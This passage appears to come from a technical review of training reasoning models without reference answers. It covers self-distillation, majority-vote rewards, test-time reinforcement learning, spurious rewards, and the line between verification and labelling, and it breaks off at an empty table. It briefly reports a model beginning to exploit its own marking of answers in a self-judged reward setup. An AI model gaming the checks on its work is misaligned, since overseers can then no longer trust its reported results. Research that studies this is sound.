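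Qiu and Agarwal compared the two methods with thinking on for both teacher and student. Without the solution, the teacher would be identical to the student and provide no training signal, so any gain has to come from the addition to the teacher's prompt. After 100 steps, the three Qwen3 models were 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting points with the purified targets and 1.9 to 3.6 points below them with the standard ones. With the same loss function for both kinds of target, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model went from 55.8% to 58.5% with purified targets and to 52.4% with standard ones. A run with purified solutions to different problems would show whether the gain depends on the right solution or, as in Ichihara and colleagues' runs, on having a worked example in the prompt.

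### Suppressed doubt

Seeing the solution can also make the teacher worse. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* According to Shrestha and Tessier's summary, richer context in the teacher's prompt can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and the student then does worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. This is a token-level form of the imitation gap, since the teacher has the answer and can skip checks that the student still needs.

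He and colleagues measured how putting the solution in the teacher's prompt changed its probabilities for particular words the student had written. The probability of "wait" fell to about a third of its former value on a geometric average, while those of "but" and "check" fell by about 30% and 20%. Solutions to different problems had much the same effect. Among tokens that were shifted noticeably by both the problem's own solution and one from a different problem, more than 91% moved in the same direction.

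Even a much stronger teacher was less effective when it saw the solution. When a 4-billion-parameter model taught Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking off for both and no cap, the student averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks if the teacher saw only the problem and 51.2% if it also saw the solution. The student's responses were also shorter when the teacher saw the solution.

It is less clear whether the missing words cause the harm. Zhang and colleagues removed or reduced the loss wherever the student wrote a word such as "wait", so that training no longer directly discouraged it. The trained models used these words about as often as before, and accuracy didn't improve. They also found that the teacher suppressed the words both in the setup where accuracy rose and in the one where it fell. Doubt may depend on the model's whole approach to a problem, in which case changing the loss on single tokens would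 not restore it.

Giving the teacher less detail may be a better remedy. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, replaced solutions of about 657 tokens with short hints that named a method, framed the problem or gave only its category. Students whose teacher saw the best hint scored higher than those whose teacher saw the full solution, by 1.4 points at 4B and 1.6 points at 8B. At 1.7B, the full solution did slightly better. These figures use the best checkpoint for each competition, but the framing and category hints also did better than the full solution on average in three training runs at 4B and 8B. A category hint such as "number theory" adds almost nothing to the problem. Since the teacher had thinking on, its success with this hint resembles that of the teachers with no solution.

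### When the solution no longer fits the attempt

A reference solution follows one route, and the student's attempt may depart from it. Li and colleagues found that the gap between teacher and student narrows during a response, so most of the signal comes early. Training on only the first 256 tokens of each attempt worked better than training on only the last 256, which lowered accuracy by a point. They also cite earlier work that found that the teacher's feedback becomes less relevant as the student's text drifts.

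Tasks with several turns make the mismatch worse, because an agent's actions change its situation and often can't be undone. In mathematics, by contrast, a student can abandon a line of reasoning and start again. Suppose the reference is a record of a successful customer-service run in which the agent looked up an order, changed the address and confirmed the delivery. If the student has already cancelled the order, the next step in the record is no longer possible, but a teacher with that record in its prompt may still give it a high probability.

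This may be one reason a bare list of tool names worked best as a hint when Penaloza and colleagues trained customer-service agents on a hinted teacher's runs. Other methods that Shrestha and Tessier describe go further and give the teacher general skills, written in ordinary language, instead of the run. The controlled comparisons of right, wrong and missing solutions all use problems that the student answers in a single response, so the harm from a mismatched state remains unmeasured.

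### How far this carries over to preference pairs

Some of these effects are specific to self-distillation. DPO has no cap that could reverse its direction, and both responses in a pair usually come from the same thinking mode. A developer could still recreate the confusion in DPO by having the model write the preferred responses with thinking on, then training it to produce them with thinking off. An improvement could then come from the thinking mode, even if the model also had the reference when it wrote them.

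A matched control is needed here too, because a model's improvement after training on answer-conditioned responses may come from extra practice, a worked example in the prompt or the reference itself. Lee and colleagues' comparison is one of the few for preference pairs that separate these causes, and there, too, most of the gain remained when the writer couldn't see the reference.

Qiu and Agarwal also tested a score that a developer might use to rank a preference pair. The student wrote four continuations of 128 tokens from a point just before a known error. One rule picked the continuation whose probability rose most when the teacher had the solution, and the other picked the one to which the student gave the highest probability. At 1.7B, completions of the chosen continuations were correct 63.1% of the time with the first rule and 57.4% with the second. The figures were 74.3% and 73.7%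 at 4B, and 79.3% and 80.5% at 8B, so the solution did not reliably help to choose the better text for the larger models. The critic in SWEET-RL used a similar ratio of probabilities with more success, but it was first trained on the outcomes of 15,000 conversations.

A small pilot by Qiu and Agarwal comes closer to training on answer-conditioned text. A teacher with the solution and a repair instruction in its prompt continued students' wrong attempts, and Qiu and Agarwal kept only the corrections that were right and self-contained. Student models fine-tuned on these corrections became better at predicting similar ones, but no better at recovering from errors on their own. When the corrections replaced self-distillation entirely, average accuracy on five competitions fell below the untrained model's by 7.3 points at 4B and 2.4 points at 8B. The training sets had only 100 and 82 questions,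 so this is weak evidence about larger ones. Still, filtering for correct, self-contained text did not make text written with the solution in view safe to train on in this pilot.

The results provide less evidence about problems that a model never solves, where a reference would be most useful in a pair. Ichihara and colleagues' 1.7B model had failed all 48 attempts at each of 22 competition problems. Training with the correct solutions produced only three correct responses in another 1,056 attempts. ExPO did much better on hard problems by training on whole solutions that the model wrote when shown the answer. Self-distillation never shows the student a complete solution, only adjustments to an attempt that may already have gone wrong.

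## How far can a model improve with no reference answers?

A model can train without reference answers if it treats agreement among its own attempts as a sign of correctness. On problems it already solves fairly often, this can work nearly as well as checking against an answer key. But training also makes the most common answer more common, whether right or wrong, and in long runs accuracy tends to rise and then fall.

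### Preferring the most common answer

In self-consistency preference optimization, Prasad and colleagues paired a response that gave the model's most common answer, as the preferred one, with a response that gave its least common answer. In the first round, they used a problem only if at least half of its eight responses gave the same answer. They took the loss from iterative reasoning preference optimization and weighted each pair by the difference in votes between its two answers. Weighting all pairs equally lowered GSM8K accuracy after one round from 61.0% to 58.5%.

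The model also writes new problems by imitating four existing ones. These need no reference answers, because the vote filters out problems on which the model's answers disagree too much. In the second round, the researchers raised the threshold to 70% of the votes on GSM8K and 60% on MATH, since the model had become more consistent.

The table shows the accuracy of a single response after two rounds with Llama-3 8B, a 2024 model. Current models have saturated both benchmarks, so the comparison between rows matters more than the scores.

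| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Pairs ordered by an external reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Fine-tuning on majority responses only | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| Pairs ordered by vote | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Pairs ordered by reference answers | 64.3 | 20.3 |
| Reference answers where available, votes elsewhere | 66.6 | 20.5 |

Voting came within a point of the reference answers on both benchmarks. In the second round, however, only the runs that used votes could train on the model's own new problems. The first round on GSM8K is a cleaner comparison because neither run used new problems. In that round, voting reached 61.0% and the reference answers 61.4%. The extra problems may also explain the combined method's lead.

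Voting found fewer usable problems when the model was weak. In the first round on MATH, voting produced pairs for about 600 of the original problems, compared with 2,700 for reference answers. Requiring a larger majority made the pairs more accurate but reduced their number. With a threshold of 50% of the votes, the winners were right 57 percentage points more often than the losers, and training on 1,800 pairs gave 17.4% accuracy. A threshold of 70% widened the gap to 68 points but left fewer than 700 pairs, and accuracy fell to 14.8%.

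Prasad and colleagues still used about 800 problems with known answers to choose settings and checkpoints for each benchmark except ZebraLogic, where they had none. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. They trained an instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B on the test puzzles themselves, without solutions. Its accuracy rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the 17.2% that Llama-3 70B reached without this training. Most of the improvement came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%, compared with a rise from 0.4% to 2.5% on hard ones.

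### When the popular answer is wrong

Suppose a model attempts the problem about James's letters eight times. Five attempts leave out the second friend and get 312, two get 144, and one gets the correct answer, 624. Because 312 has 63% of the votes, it passes the threshold. An attempt that got 312 becomes the preferred response, and the only correct attempt becomes the rejected one. The pair's weight is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5, the same as it would be if 312 were correct.

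If training doubles the odds of the answer 312 each round, its share of the attempts grows from 63% to 77%, 87% and then 93%. Raising the threshold to 70% in the second round would be too late, because 312 would already have 77% of the attempts. The pair's weight would also tend to grow as the votes became more lopsided.

More samples don't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways for a vote to go wrong. The model's favourite answer, the one that would win with unlimited samples, may be incorrect, or a small sample may happen to pick a different answer from the favourite. With two possible answers, $m$ attempts (an odd number) and a chance $\rho$ that each attempt is right, the second error has a probability of at most

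$$\exp\big(-2m(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2})^2\big).$$

This error shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, but the first error doesn't shrink at all. If a model is right on 60% of its attempts, a majority vote of nine attempts is right 73% of the time and a vote of 33 is right 88% of the time. If it is right on 40%, the same votes are right only 27% and 12% of the time. The votes alone don't show whether the model's accuracy is 60% or 40%.

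### Training on the test questions

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to online training. They had a model write 64 responses to each test-set question and took the most common answer as the label. They then ran GRPO on 32 of the responses, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. They used the true answers only to evaluate the model. The vote is repeated as the model changes, so a label can improve during training.

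Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 53.8% to 64.5% for Qwen3-8B with thinking off, and from 26.8% to 35.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models were also more accurate than the majority votes of the models they started from. On the AMC competition problems, single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were over 20 points more accurate than majority votes over 16 of its responses before training. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from votes as from the true answers to the same questions.

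Some of this improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems correctly and wrote about 2,300 tokens for each. After training, it answered 71.2% correctly and wrote about 620 tokens for each. A model already trained for mathematics could presumably solve more than a quarter of these problems, so part of what it learned may have been to state an answer and stop.

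Zuo and colleagues also explain why training helped on AIME 2024, where voting initially chose the right answer on only 37% of the questions. They found that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. The wrong answers varied so much that, even when voting chose one of them as the label, most of the others didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0.

That figure overstates how useful the rewards are. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, two of them agree, and the other six give six different answers. The two matching attempts wrongly get a reward of 1 and the other six correctly get 0, so the rewards are 75% accurate. But the GRPO update then makes the matching wrong answer more likely. If one of the six had been right, the update would also have made the right answer less likely.

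### Why accuracy rises and then falls

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides rewards that need no human labels into two kinds. Intrinsic rewards come from the model itself, through either agreement among its responses or its confidence in them. External rewards come from outside the model, for example from a program that checks the answer or a body of existing text.

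For intrinsic rewards, they start from the objective behind DPO, with a penalty scaled by $\beta$ for drifting from the current model. If a share $p$ of the responses give the majority answer, the best model under this objective gives it with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each training step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. Repeating the step drives the answer's share towards 100%, so the model ends up giving its initial most common answer every time. He et al. call this sharpening.

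If training only sharpened the starting model's answer distribution, accuracy could not exceed that of the starting model's majority vote. TTRL can exceed this limit because the same network answers every question, so an update on one question can change the most likely answer to another. Actual updates also go only part of the way to the ideal, and an answer's share of the samples can keep rising without reaching 100%. How long training helps therefore has to be determined by experiment.

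He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as rewards based on true answers. Later, the model's answers to each problem became more and more uniform while its accuracy on three competitions fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of responses, but the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

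Other intrinsic rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the model's responses too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about each next token, made the model repeat itself. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting.

To look at sharpening directly, they trained the model on one problem at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 of 25 cases, training reinforced the answer the model already favoured. It changed whether the answer was right in only three cases. Yet when they trained on six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

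Whether training collapsed also depended on the size of the dataset. Over 600 steps, it collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. Training remained stable even with 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. He and colleagues suggest this is because a small dataset changes the model's behaviour mainly on those few problems. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the model moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32.

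This would help to explain why TTRL works on small test sets, but training on a small set can still fail. When Wang and colleagues trained five models on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, all four methods they compared collapsed for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. These two models had started with accuracies of 0.3% and 0.8%, so voting had few correct attempts to reinforce.

He and colleagues use the collapse to test a model's potential. They count the steps of majority-vote training before fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach that point also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The step count predicted these gains better than pass@k did, and measuring it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running the full training.

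With the settings that need less compute, though, three of the seven models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted between 112 and 195. The test may therefore separate two groups of models more reliably than it ranks models within a group. The training needs no true answers, but someone must know them to tell when the rewards have become wrong, although He and colleagues describe the test as needing none.

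### Weighting the votes

Several 2026 methods try to limit the damage from unreliable votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only when agreement is strong and marks some answers as probably wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against keeping only the winning answer, because this discards information in the other votes about the model's uncertainty.

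Wang and colleagues use online DPO with 32 responses per question. When the majority vote is weak, their method gives more weight to pairs that the model already orders the same way as the vote. These pairs produce small updates, so labels from a weak majority have less influence. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9% under TTRL but rose to 45.3% with this method.

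Across five models and six benchmarks, the method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 cases. Two of those 24 are the AIME 2025 runs in which every method collapsed, and excluding them leaves 22 of 28. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method addresses only errors caused by small samples. If the model's most common answer is wrong but has a large majority, the method still treats it as a reliable label.

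*SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still takes its reward from the vote, but uses the model's internal activations to weight questions and responses. It averages the activations over each response to get one vector per response, then compares the vectors for each question. It gives more weight to questions whose responses differ substantially but still share some structure, and to responses that differ from the average in ways that the other responses also do.

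| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.5 | 37.7 |
| Rewards for low entropy at each token | 37.2 | 22.4 |
| Majority-vote rewards | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| Majority-vote rewards with SpeCal | 45.6 | 50.3 |
| Rewards from true answers | 46.7 | 51.1 |

Averaged over three training runs, plain voting produced about three quarters of the gain from true answers for both models, and SpeCal raised that to 94%. The entropy reward helped one model but made the other much worse, so confidence seems a less dependable guide than agreement.

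Activations, like votes, come from the model, and a shared misconception can make both look consistent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, and this outside evidence can overturn a popular wrong answer. In the letters problem, however, a calculator would confirm that 3 × 2 × 52 is 312. Noticing the second friend would take a separate reading of the question.

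### Solutions the model writes for its own teacher

Votes can also replace the reference solution in on-policy self-distillation. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample eight attempts at a problem. If at least half end in the same answer, the longest of those goes into the teacher's prompt as a pseudo-solution. The student then trains on the attempts that ended in other answers. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

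| Training | Qwen3-4B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-4B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 43.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| TTRL | 41.8 | 43.5 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| GRPO with true answers | 45.9 | 45.4 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| Self-distillation with reference solutions | 46.3 | 52.0 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| Self-distillation with pseudo-solutions | 49.5 | 54.3 | 77.1 | 78.0 |

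The pseudo-solutions worked at least as well as the reference solutions, although 13.3% of them had the wrong answer in a check of 64 problems. Their lead is uncertain because Li and colleagues report the best checkpoint and had not yet repeated the runs with different random seeds. In a separate set of experiments, the 8B model scored 57.1% with the same number of attempts and the same voting threshold, so other settings can change the score by more than the 2.3-point lead over reference solutions.

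The large gains with thinking off may come partly from the method's capped loss, since a very small cap can lengthen a student's reasoning almost regardless of what its teacher has read. Giving the teacher pseudo-solutions to different problems would help test this. The pseudo-solution's reasoning did matter for the 8B model, which ended up below its starting score when the teacher saw only the majority answer.

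*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports such a control with a different, uncapped loss. Of the model's solutions that reach the majority answer, the teacher receives the one with the highest average token probability, and the student trains on all its attempts. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately on 83 AMC questions and on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, then tested it on the same questions.

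| What the teacher sees | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 66.0 | 43.9 |
| A placeholder with no content | 66.6 | 44.8 |
| The majority answer only | 69.5 | 47.2 |
| The majority solution to another question | 69.9 | 47.7 |
| The majority solution to this question | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| A solution checked against the true answer | 76.9 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain came from having a solution to the same question, which is clearer evidence that content matters than most experiments with supplied solutions provide. But the student trained on the test questions, where such a solution is bound to be especially useful, so the comparison doesn't show how much content would matter for new questions. The full method did transfer to some extent, since training on AMC alone raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 32.5% to 39.5%, about as much as GRPO on true answers did.

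Gkountouras and colleagues then sorted 1,493 results for individual questions by the state of the vote before training.

| Majority answer before training | Number of results | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with less than half of the votes | 239 | +21.5 |
| Right, with at least half | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong, with less than half | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 |

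The method helps most when the model tends towards the right answer but often gives others. Confident mistakes caused harm but made up less than 3% of the results. That share would presumably be higher on problems that are easy to misread in a particular way, like the letters problem.

Some gains went beyond sharpening. The model failed 12 of the AMC questions in all 32 attempts before training, but solved about four of them at least once afterward.

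In the same study, self-consistency preference optimization raised AMC accuracy only from 66.0% to 66.4%. The 83 questions yielded just 12 preference pairs, so the result shows that the method needs many problems, but it is little evidence of how well the method would work with enough of them.

### When a program gives the verdict

A program can check an answer without relying on the model's judgment. Some tasks, as He and colleagues point out, are much easier to check than to solve. In *LADDER* (2025), for example, a model tries to integrate a function, and a program checks the result numerically at sample points. *AlphaProof* (2025) trained on millions of problems translated into formal language, and a proof checker tested each attempt.

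*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a model on programming tasks without any problems or solutions from people. Running code produces the reference answers and checks the model's work. Suppose the model writes a short function and chooses an input. Running the function gives the correct output, which the model can then practise predicting without running the code. If five of eight attempts predict 12 but the function returns 15, those five get no reward, whereas majority voting would have made 12 the label.

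Self-play alone doesn't protect against wrong labels. In *R-Zero* (2025), one model writes problems for another and is rewarded most when the solver is about 50% confident. This keeps the problems at a useful difficulty, but the labels come from a majority vote, so a mistake that most of the answers share can still become the training target. Executing code shows what a program does, but not whether it does what someone wanted.

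He and colleagues tested a case in between, using a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it reached the target. Training on these judgements worked better than training on a confidence reward. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own marking, but then recovered.

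The researchers count the model's marking of arithmetic answers as an external reward because the check is easy. But the verdict still came from the model, although a few lines of code could have checked the arithmetic exactly. The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two marking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved from about 60% to over 80% with both.

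### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the rewards contained useful information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning greatly improved Qwen models' mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong. Gkountouras and colleagues summarise the work as showing that training amplified reasoning habits the models already had, and that the same rewards largely failed on other model families.

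Random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction, even though they favour no response on average. Their effects should cancel out, but GRPO's cap on updates can prevent this. Suppose the cap stops an update once a token's probability has changed by a fifth. A token at 90% would have to reach 108%, which is impossible, so the cap never stops upward updates, but it stops downward ones at 72%. Random rewards can then make likely tokens more likely, which helps if what the model usually does works well.

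Contamination is another possible cause, since training may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall solutions to MATH test problems it had already seen. Neither explanation requires the reward to identify correct answers. This casts doubt on the largest TTRL gains, which came from the Qwen2.5-Math models, and may explain why Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with 32 mostly wrong labels.

Majority votes nevertheless seem to carry some real information. They improved Llama-3.1-8B by 8.2 points on average in TTRL, and they helped the Llama-based model in *SpeCal*, whereas entropy rewards harmed it. Llama models can be less stable, though. When He and colleagues trained on votes, the rewards had become almost entirely wrong by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

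*Spurious Rewards* recommends testing any new training signal on several model families and against a signal that contains no information. Gkountouras and colleagues did both. Their method improved 34 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark across four families, while the uninformative signal, an empty placeholder, had almost no effect on the one model they tried it with. They also tested the AMC-trained Qwen model on 29 questions from AIME 2026, which are too recent to have been in its original training data. The majority vote was right on 15 questions before training and 17 after, but the accuracy of single responses did not change by more than chance would explain.

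## Where does verification end and labelling begin?

Researchers who train models without reference answers usually compare their results with those from training that uses reference answers, but they don't agree on what to call the second kind of training. When a program compares a model's final answer with a known one, some call the result a verifiable reward, while others call the known answer a gold label and the training supervised.

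*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes mathematical correctness as a "free, scalable reward". It lists STaR among label-free self-improvement methods because STaR needs "only binary answer verification". It also says that the reward in all the listed methods comes entirely from the model's own outputs. That isn't true of STaR, which needs a known answer for every training question and puts some of those answers in the prompt.

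*TraPO* (2025) describes training that checks answers against known ones as supervised, and calls the known answers ground-truth labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) treats such labels as costly, and its method chooses which questions are worth labelling. *DE-Venus* (2026) combines the two terms in "verified labels", which it notes are expensive.

### The answer as a label, the reasoning as missing data

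Let $J$ be the probability that the model reaches the reference answer $a^*$, added up over every line of reasoning $z$, as in the argument for self-explanations. If a match earns a reward of 1, $J$ is also the average reward, so reinforcement learning tries to raise $J$. A supervised learner with $a^*$ as its label would raise $\log J$, the log-likelihood of that label. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla J = J\,\nabla\log J.$$

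On any one problem, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The likelihood gradient itself is

$$\nabla\log J=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x,a^*)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x),$$

which averages over the lines of reasoning that reach the answer, in proportion to how often the model uses each one.

Suppose a model solves the problem about James's letters on 10% of its attempts, 6% by counting pages first and 4% by counting letters first. The likelihood gradient gives these methods weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The expected-reward gradient gives them 0.06 and 0.04, which is the same update at a tenth of the size.

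In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) built a training method, TRICE, on the likelihood version. They treat the answers as labels and the reasoning as a latent variable, which affects the data but doesn't appear in it. On this view, STaR is a biased form of a standard algorithm for incomplete data, and it gives too little weight to hard questions when its hints fail. TRICE stores one successful piece of reasoning per question, initially written with a hint. During training, the model writes new reasoning without a hint, which replaces the stored version if it reaches the right answer. A question with a success rate of $J$ gets a replacement about once every $1/J$ attempts, but it stays in training throughout. Phan and colleagues report that TRICE outperformed both STaR and fine-tuning on human-written reasoning.

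The factor $J$ matters when a model trains on many problems at once. Supervised learning pushes hardest on the examples the model gets most wrong, while expected reward almost ignores them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses each objective as a weight on $\nabla J$:

| Success rate | Expected reward, $1$ | GRPO, $1/\sqrt{J(1-J)}$ | Likelihood, $1/J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
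| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 |

GRPO's weighting of hard problems falls between those of the other two, but it gives a problem that the model almost always solves as much weight as one it almost never solves. These weights are idealised, since a group in which every attempt fails provides no learning signal under GRPO.

The paper's method, MaxRL, averages the gradient over successful attempts only, so it approaches the likelihood gradient as the number of attempts grows. At a success rate of 1%, MaxRL with 16 attempts gives a problem a weight of about 15, compared with 100 under the likelihood gradient. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks with two Qwen3 models. Its pass@k was also higher than both the untrained model's and GRPO's in seven of eight comparisons.

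The same paper describes an experiment that helps to clarify the terms "verification" and "labelling". An image classifier normally trains by maximum likelihood directly on the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have labelled by subject. In some runs, the classifier instead guessed a class and received a reward of 1 if the guess matched the label. Training on expected reward made little progress from a low starting accuracy, even with many guesses per image, while MaxRL closely tracked ordinary supervised training once it had enough guesses. Every run used the same labels, and they were still labels when used to check guesses.

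Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, conclude that most reinforcement learning on language models "looks like supervised learning", except that the model generates the outputs it trains on. They also note that the comparison is limited, because raising $\log J$ is maximum likelihood only when there is a single correct answer. If many outputs are correct, as with programs, $J$ sums their probabilities and no single output is the label.

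When a question has one numerical answer, answer matching supervises only that answer, so describing the reasoning as "supervised" is misleading.

### A worked solution as a reward

The comparison also works in the other direction. The gradient for fine-tuning on a reference solution $s$ is

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y=s\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

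This has the form of a reinforcement learning policy gradient, with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(s\mid x)$ if the model's response reproduces the solution $s$ exactly and 0 otherwise. The model writes $s$ with probability $\pi_\theta(s\mid x)$, which cancels the reward and leaves the ordinary fine-tuning gradient.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, state this identity. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), from the same month, gives a looser version, in which fine-tuning is a policy gradient on fixed data with every advantage set to 1. *GFT* (2026) repeats the exact identity and calls fine-tuning a degenerate case of reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) instead simplifies GRPO until its gradient has the same form as that of fine-tuning on the model's own successful responses.

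Suppose the reference solution to the letters problem counts pages first. Fine-tuning on it treats every word as a label and raises the probability of that one text. The answer check shares the same formula but uses only the numerical answer as a label, so it rewards either method in any wording.

The identity also doesn't describe how such training runs in practice. For the 200-token expert solution discussed earlier, with a log-probability of −400, a model would need about $10^{174}$ attempts to produce one match. Fine-tuning avoids this search by supplying the text. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes that the text before each predicted token still comes from the demonstration, so the model doesn't practise continuing from its own mistakes.

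Wu and colleagues call their identity a theoretical lens, but they also blame the $1/\pi_\theta$ factor for poor generalisation, arguing that it makes updates too large when the solution is improbable. That explanation is doubtful, because the factor cancels in the gradient on the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. This gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the target, so no component can exceed 1 in size.

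Their remedy, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, nevertheless worked. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.2% with the change. The corresponding averages for Llama-3.1-8B were 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0%. A simpler explanation may be that the model then learns mostly from the parts of a solution that it might have written itself. This would fit most of the ExPO experiments, in which self-explanations outperformed expert solutions.

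### What DPO does with checked pairs

In a simple version of answer-checked DPO, the winner is a random correct attempt and the loser a random incorrect one. Averaged over such pairs, the first update on a problem follows

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla\log J-\nabla\log(1-J)\big)=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\log\frac{J}{1-J},$$

so it raises the log-odds of reaching the reference answer. If the developer uses every right–wrong pair, the expected number of pairs is proportional to $J(1-J)$. That factor then cancels and leaves a multiple of $\nabla J$. DPO therefore starts in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the answer label.

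After the first update they differ, because DPO reweights the same fixed pairs as the model changes. The DPO loss can also fall while correct responses become less likely, but neither $J$ nor $\log J$ can improve when that happens. The likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added to this loss restores part of the supervised objective.

### The information in one check

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, one check of a fresh attempt carries at most

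$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses this formula to argue for training on problems with a success rate near 50%, where a check carries a full bit. At 10% it carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08.

The average doesn't show that a pass carries much more information than a failure. At a success rate of 10%, a pass carries $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, as much as telling the model the answer. A failure carries 0.15 bits, since it rules out only one guess. Eight attempts together carry at most 3.8 bits, and less if several give the same wrong number.

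A worked solution can carry far more information than a check. The expert solution with a log-probability of −400 contains 577 bits under the model, as much as about 1,200 checks at 0.47 bits each. But many of those bits concern the wording and the order of the steps. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that a reward provides little information but all of it concerns success, while a demonstration doesn't indicate which of its details matter.

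One experiment limited how many parameters training could change. With only 13 trainable parameters (26 bytes), GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while fine-tuning on solutions reached 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and fine-tuning reached 84%. Fine-tuning needed around a million parameters to work well.

The experiment doesn't show that the amount of information made the difference. GRPO trained on the model's own writing and fine-tuning on someone else's, so the source of the text changed too. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses would have separated the two. The starting score of 76% is also uncertain, because another table in the paper, with figures from a different study, lists 88.2% for the untrained model. Much of the rise may therefore reflect a change in how the model presents its answers.

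A signal can carry little information and still be a label. An ImageNet label, for example, picks one of 1,000 classes, which takes at most 10 bits. But because an answer check carries so little information, it can convey little of someone else's method, unlike a worked solution.

### Three questions behind one word

Calling a signal "verified" can suggest that nobody had to know the answer beforehand, that the model trained only on its own text, or that the check accepts every valid output. A signal can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The third column of the table assumes that the developer gave the writer no reference and added no reference text to the training set.

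| Signal | Who had to know the answer beforehand | Text the model trains on | What the check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
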